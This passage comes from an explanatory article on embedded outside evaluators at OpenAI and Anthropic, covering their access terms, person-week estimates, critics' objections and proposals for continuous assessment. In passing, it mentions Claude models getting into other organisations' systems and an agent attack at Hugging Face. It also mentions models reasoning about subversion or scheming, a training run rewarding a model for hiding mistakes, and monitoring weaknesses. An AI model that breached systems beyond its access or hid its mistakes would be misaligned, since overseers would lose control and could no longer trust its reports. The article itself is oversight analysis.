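The first three total about 13 person-weeks, an eighth of what Apollo plans. The true total could be slightly higher, because the investigators of the attack may have done more work away from OpenAI's offices. It could also be slightly lower, because the table includes some time twice if the same person took part in both summer exercises.

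Both reviews of monitoring systems found previously unknown weaknesses. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes when they published their summary.

The expert time that Anthropic reported for its in-house alignment assessment of Opus 4.6 came to about 22 person-weeks at most. Apollo plans nearly five times as much, 104 person-weeks, but will spread it over four claims and probably several models. An equal split would give each claim about 26 person-weeks.

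### Why four months inside is not a four-month window

None of these assessments was timed to the release of a particular model. METR and Redwood examined monitoring systems and an attack that had already happened. Apollo will look at training, tests and internal use. If OpenAI released a model in the second month of Apollo's stay, Apollo's later work on it would fall outside that model's testing window.

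Apollo did not say when its pilot would begin, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch report. The agreement also limits Apollo's access to particular models and periods, so the six researchers may not have access to an important model while they are embedded at OpenAI.

Apollo's three days with GPT-6 Astra therefore can't be compared with its four months at OpenAI to show that outside testing time has grown fortyfold. A fair comparison will be possible only if Apollo or OpenAI publishes the date Apollo first received a checkpoint of a model that OpenAI later released. That date could be months before release, which would be a real change from earlier practice.

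### The September pledges

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in September that his company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators, and described an ongoing arrangement. On 12 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft signalled general support, according to Charnock and colleagues.

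Charnock and colleagues define "employee-like" access as the access given to staff who do similar risk assessments, or to senior alignment researchers. They think evaluators should also get any further information they ask for unless the developer gives a specific reason to refuse.

OpenAI soon named four areas of work and seven principles for outside assessors, according to Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026). One of the principles gives developers time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them. At the end of the month, Apollo Research welcomed the pledges in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), but warned that they might achieve little if evaluators had too little access or too few resources, or if developers ignored their findings when making decisions.

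### What OpenAI agreed to in November

On 16 November OpenAI named Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its first embedded assessors. It said they would have access to "some of the same internal resources" its researchers use, including checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes its own access as "scoped", and the details of the agreement show what that means in practice:

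- OpenAI can withhold information because sharing it would be technically infeasible, a security risk or a threat to its intellectual property. It can't withhold something just because it looks bad.
- OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may talk to, although Apollo can suggest others. If anyone else approaches Apollo, it has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.
- Apollo can't publish information from those conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.
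- OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential material, including the evidence behind a conclusion. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect what it concluded.

Apollo plans to publish two reports, one on the incentives in training and the other on tests, internal use and whether anyone could detect a model's reasoning about subversion.

The other three assessors have different tasks. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. It will set its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope was narrower than METR had proposed. In October, METR had said that outside experimenters should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to what an employee studying the same question would have. METR has also preliminarily agreed to assess OpenAI's monitoring again.

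Transluce, a research lab, will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests. Mother Jones reports that Transluce can use only the models, documents and researchers that OpenAI approves in advance. Goodfire studies what happens inside models and will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that its own researchers are the "primary audience" for Goodfire's work. That sounds more like consultancy than an outside check, though Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns.

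### Critics and the companies' reasons

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, thinks the access is much too narrow. She told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, who "help you find your blind spots", and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Boise State Public Radio, 2026).

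Tomek Korbak, who was OpenAI's technical contact for the outsiders investigating the Hugging Face attack, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. OpenAI had fired him and two other safety employees by then, so he isn't neutral, but he knew better than most people what outsiders had needed from the company.

Mother Jones objects that OpenAI can approve the members of some research teams and set different terms for each assessor. The magazine discloses that its parent organisation has sued OpenAI. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz is more favourable in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). He thinks OpenAI chose credible assessors and voluntarily allowed valuable work, but he concludes that the terms do not meet Altman's commitment.

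OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list and can seek official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, said the assessors would get deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

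Companies have reasons to set limits. Reuters reports that they worry about evaluators taking proprietary information to rivals. Charnock and colleagues add that people on the premises may come across secrets unrelated to their assessment, and that a developer may fear legal or reputational damage from what they find. The legal risk was evident in the same week as OpenAI's announcement, when California sued the company and the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control.

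These reasons justify some of the restrictions better than others. Unlimited access to Slack would expose outsiders to much unrelated material, so a company could reasonably offer only certain channels. Letting the company choose whom evaluators interview is harder to defend, because it could leave out an employee who disagrees with the official account, even if it withheld no documents. Supervision and secure devices deal with leaks more directly. METR and Redwood accepted both during the summer review, when OpenAI accompanied their researchers on site and the computers it issued stayed in the building.

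The critics are right that the November terms fall short of employee-like access, but the terms do improve on the summer's rules for publication. METR and Redwood gave OpenAI a 61-page report on its monitoring and agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the two groups couldn't independently disclose that it had. Apollo, by contrast, can tell readers that something is missing and how much it matters.

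### Anthropic's choice of Accenture

Anthropic named the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leading the work. Anthropic says evaluators will have access comparable to an employee's, so that they can observe training, speak to staff and examine how the company builds and deploys its models. Tom's Guide reports that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. The article doesn't say how many people will do the work or for how many weeks, so Accenture's work can't go into the person-week comparison.

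Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for the assessment, and the two companies have had a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. If Accenture publishes something that damages Anthropic, it could lose that other business as well as the assessment fee.

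Accenture may still find real problems, and a large consulting company can probably supply more people than a nonprofit. Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has settled the standards for access, reporting and funding. It is discussing pilots with nonprofits, which would use their own money. METR is investigating the incidents in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems. An assessment by a body with no commercial tie to Anthropic would make a favourable verdict from Accenture easier to believe.

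### Turning access into evidence

*In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026), an article from the American think tank Brookings, is about how to make sure that evaluators' new access to company operations produces useful results. A team can spend months inside a company and still be unable to support a conclusion if it can't run the decisive experiment or show readers what it found.

The three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had far more material than they could read in six days, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. They reported that these agents had much worse judgement and reliability than human researchers. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong or overconfident, or left out key details. More time would have let the researchers read more of the transcripts themselves, and access to the model would have let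 them test their explanations of what the agents under investigation had done.

Apollo's rules on staff conversations create a similar gap. If an engineer tells Apollo that a training run rewarded a model for hiding mistakes, Apollo can look for the relevant rewards and transcripts and report what they show. But if those records are outside its agreed scope and OpenAI won't confirm the engineer's account, Apollo can report only that OpenAI declined to confirm something. An employee with the same tip could ask colleagues or open the records.

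In-house teams would keep an advantage even if outside evaluators faced fewer restrictions. Apollo Research accepts that developers have much more context and expertise on their own training runs than outsiders could feasibly acquire. But it argues that detecting scheming takes different skills from building models, and that one outside group can develop those skills and use them at several companies. A trusted outsider could also examine sensitive records and publish only the conclusion, making a developer's claims more believable without revealing the developer's secrets. Apollo adds that pooling expertise this way works only if such assessments become the norm rather than a one-off deal with a single developer.

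### The case for staying

Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments, in which evaluators don't leave after a fixed period. Models and the systems around them change quickly, so evaluators have to track the changes, look into new concerns and check that the company's fixes still work. METR and Redwood's summer review of OpenAI's monitoring supports this. It covered the system as it stood on or before 21 July, when OpenAI was already expanding it. A team still there in the autumn could have examined the expanded version and tested the fixes.

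Under the proposal, evaluators would at a minimum examine how a company monitors its internal AI agents, what those agents are allowed to do, and whether its models are aligned. They would publish detailed reports at least every three months. The company could remove sensitive information but not unfavourable findings, and the evaluators would say whether any redaction affected their conclusions. Serious problems that the company left unresolved would go to its board or a similar oversight body, and eventually to a government if that failed. Until continuous assessment is feasible, regular visits of flexible length would be acceptable, with extra investigations after serious incidents.

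Inspectors already work on site in nuclear power, banking and food production, which makes placing evaluators inside AI companies look practical. But inspectors in those industries often have legal powers, while AI developers still admit evaluators voluntarily. The law is starting to require outside checks. Illinois' SB 315 requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year to check that they comply with the act.

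Continuous assessment would take a lot of skilled people. If Apollo's team of six were the standard size, five developers would need 30 full-time evaluators, about the number of technical researchers UK AISI had in May 2024. Evaluators who spend years in one company's offices may also come to share its assumptions, which is one reason to rotate staff or use more than one organisation.

Quarterly reports also aren't timed to model releases. If a company releases a model the day after one report, the public could wait three months for the next. Evaluators inside the company could brief its leaders sooner, but people outside would still need a separate finding on the final checkpoint before release. The evaluators would need enough days with that checkpoint to produce one, however long they had already worked inside the company.
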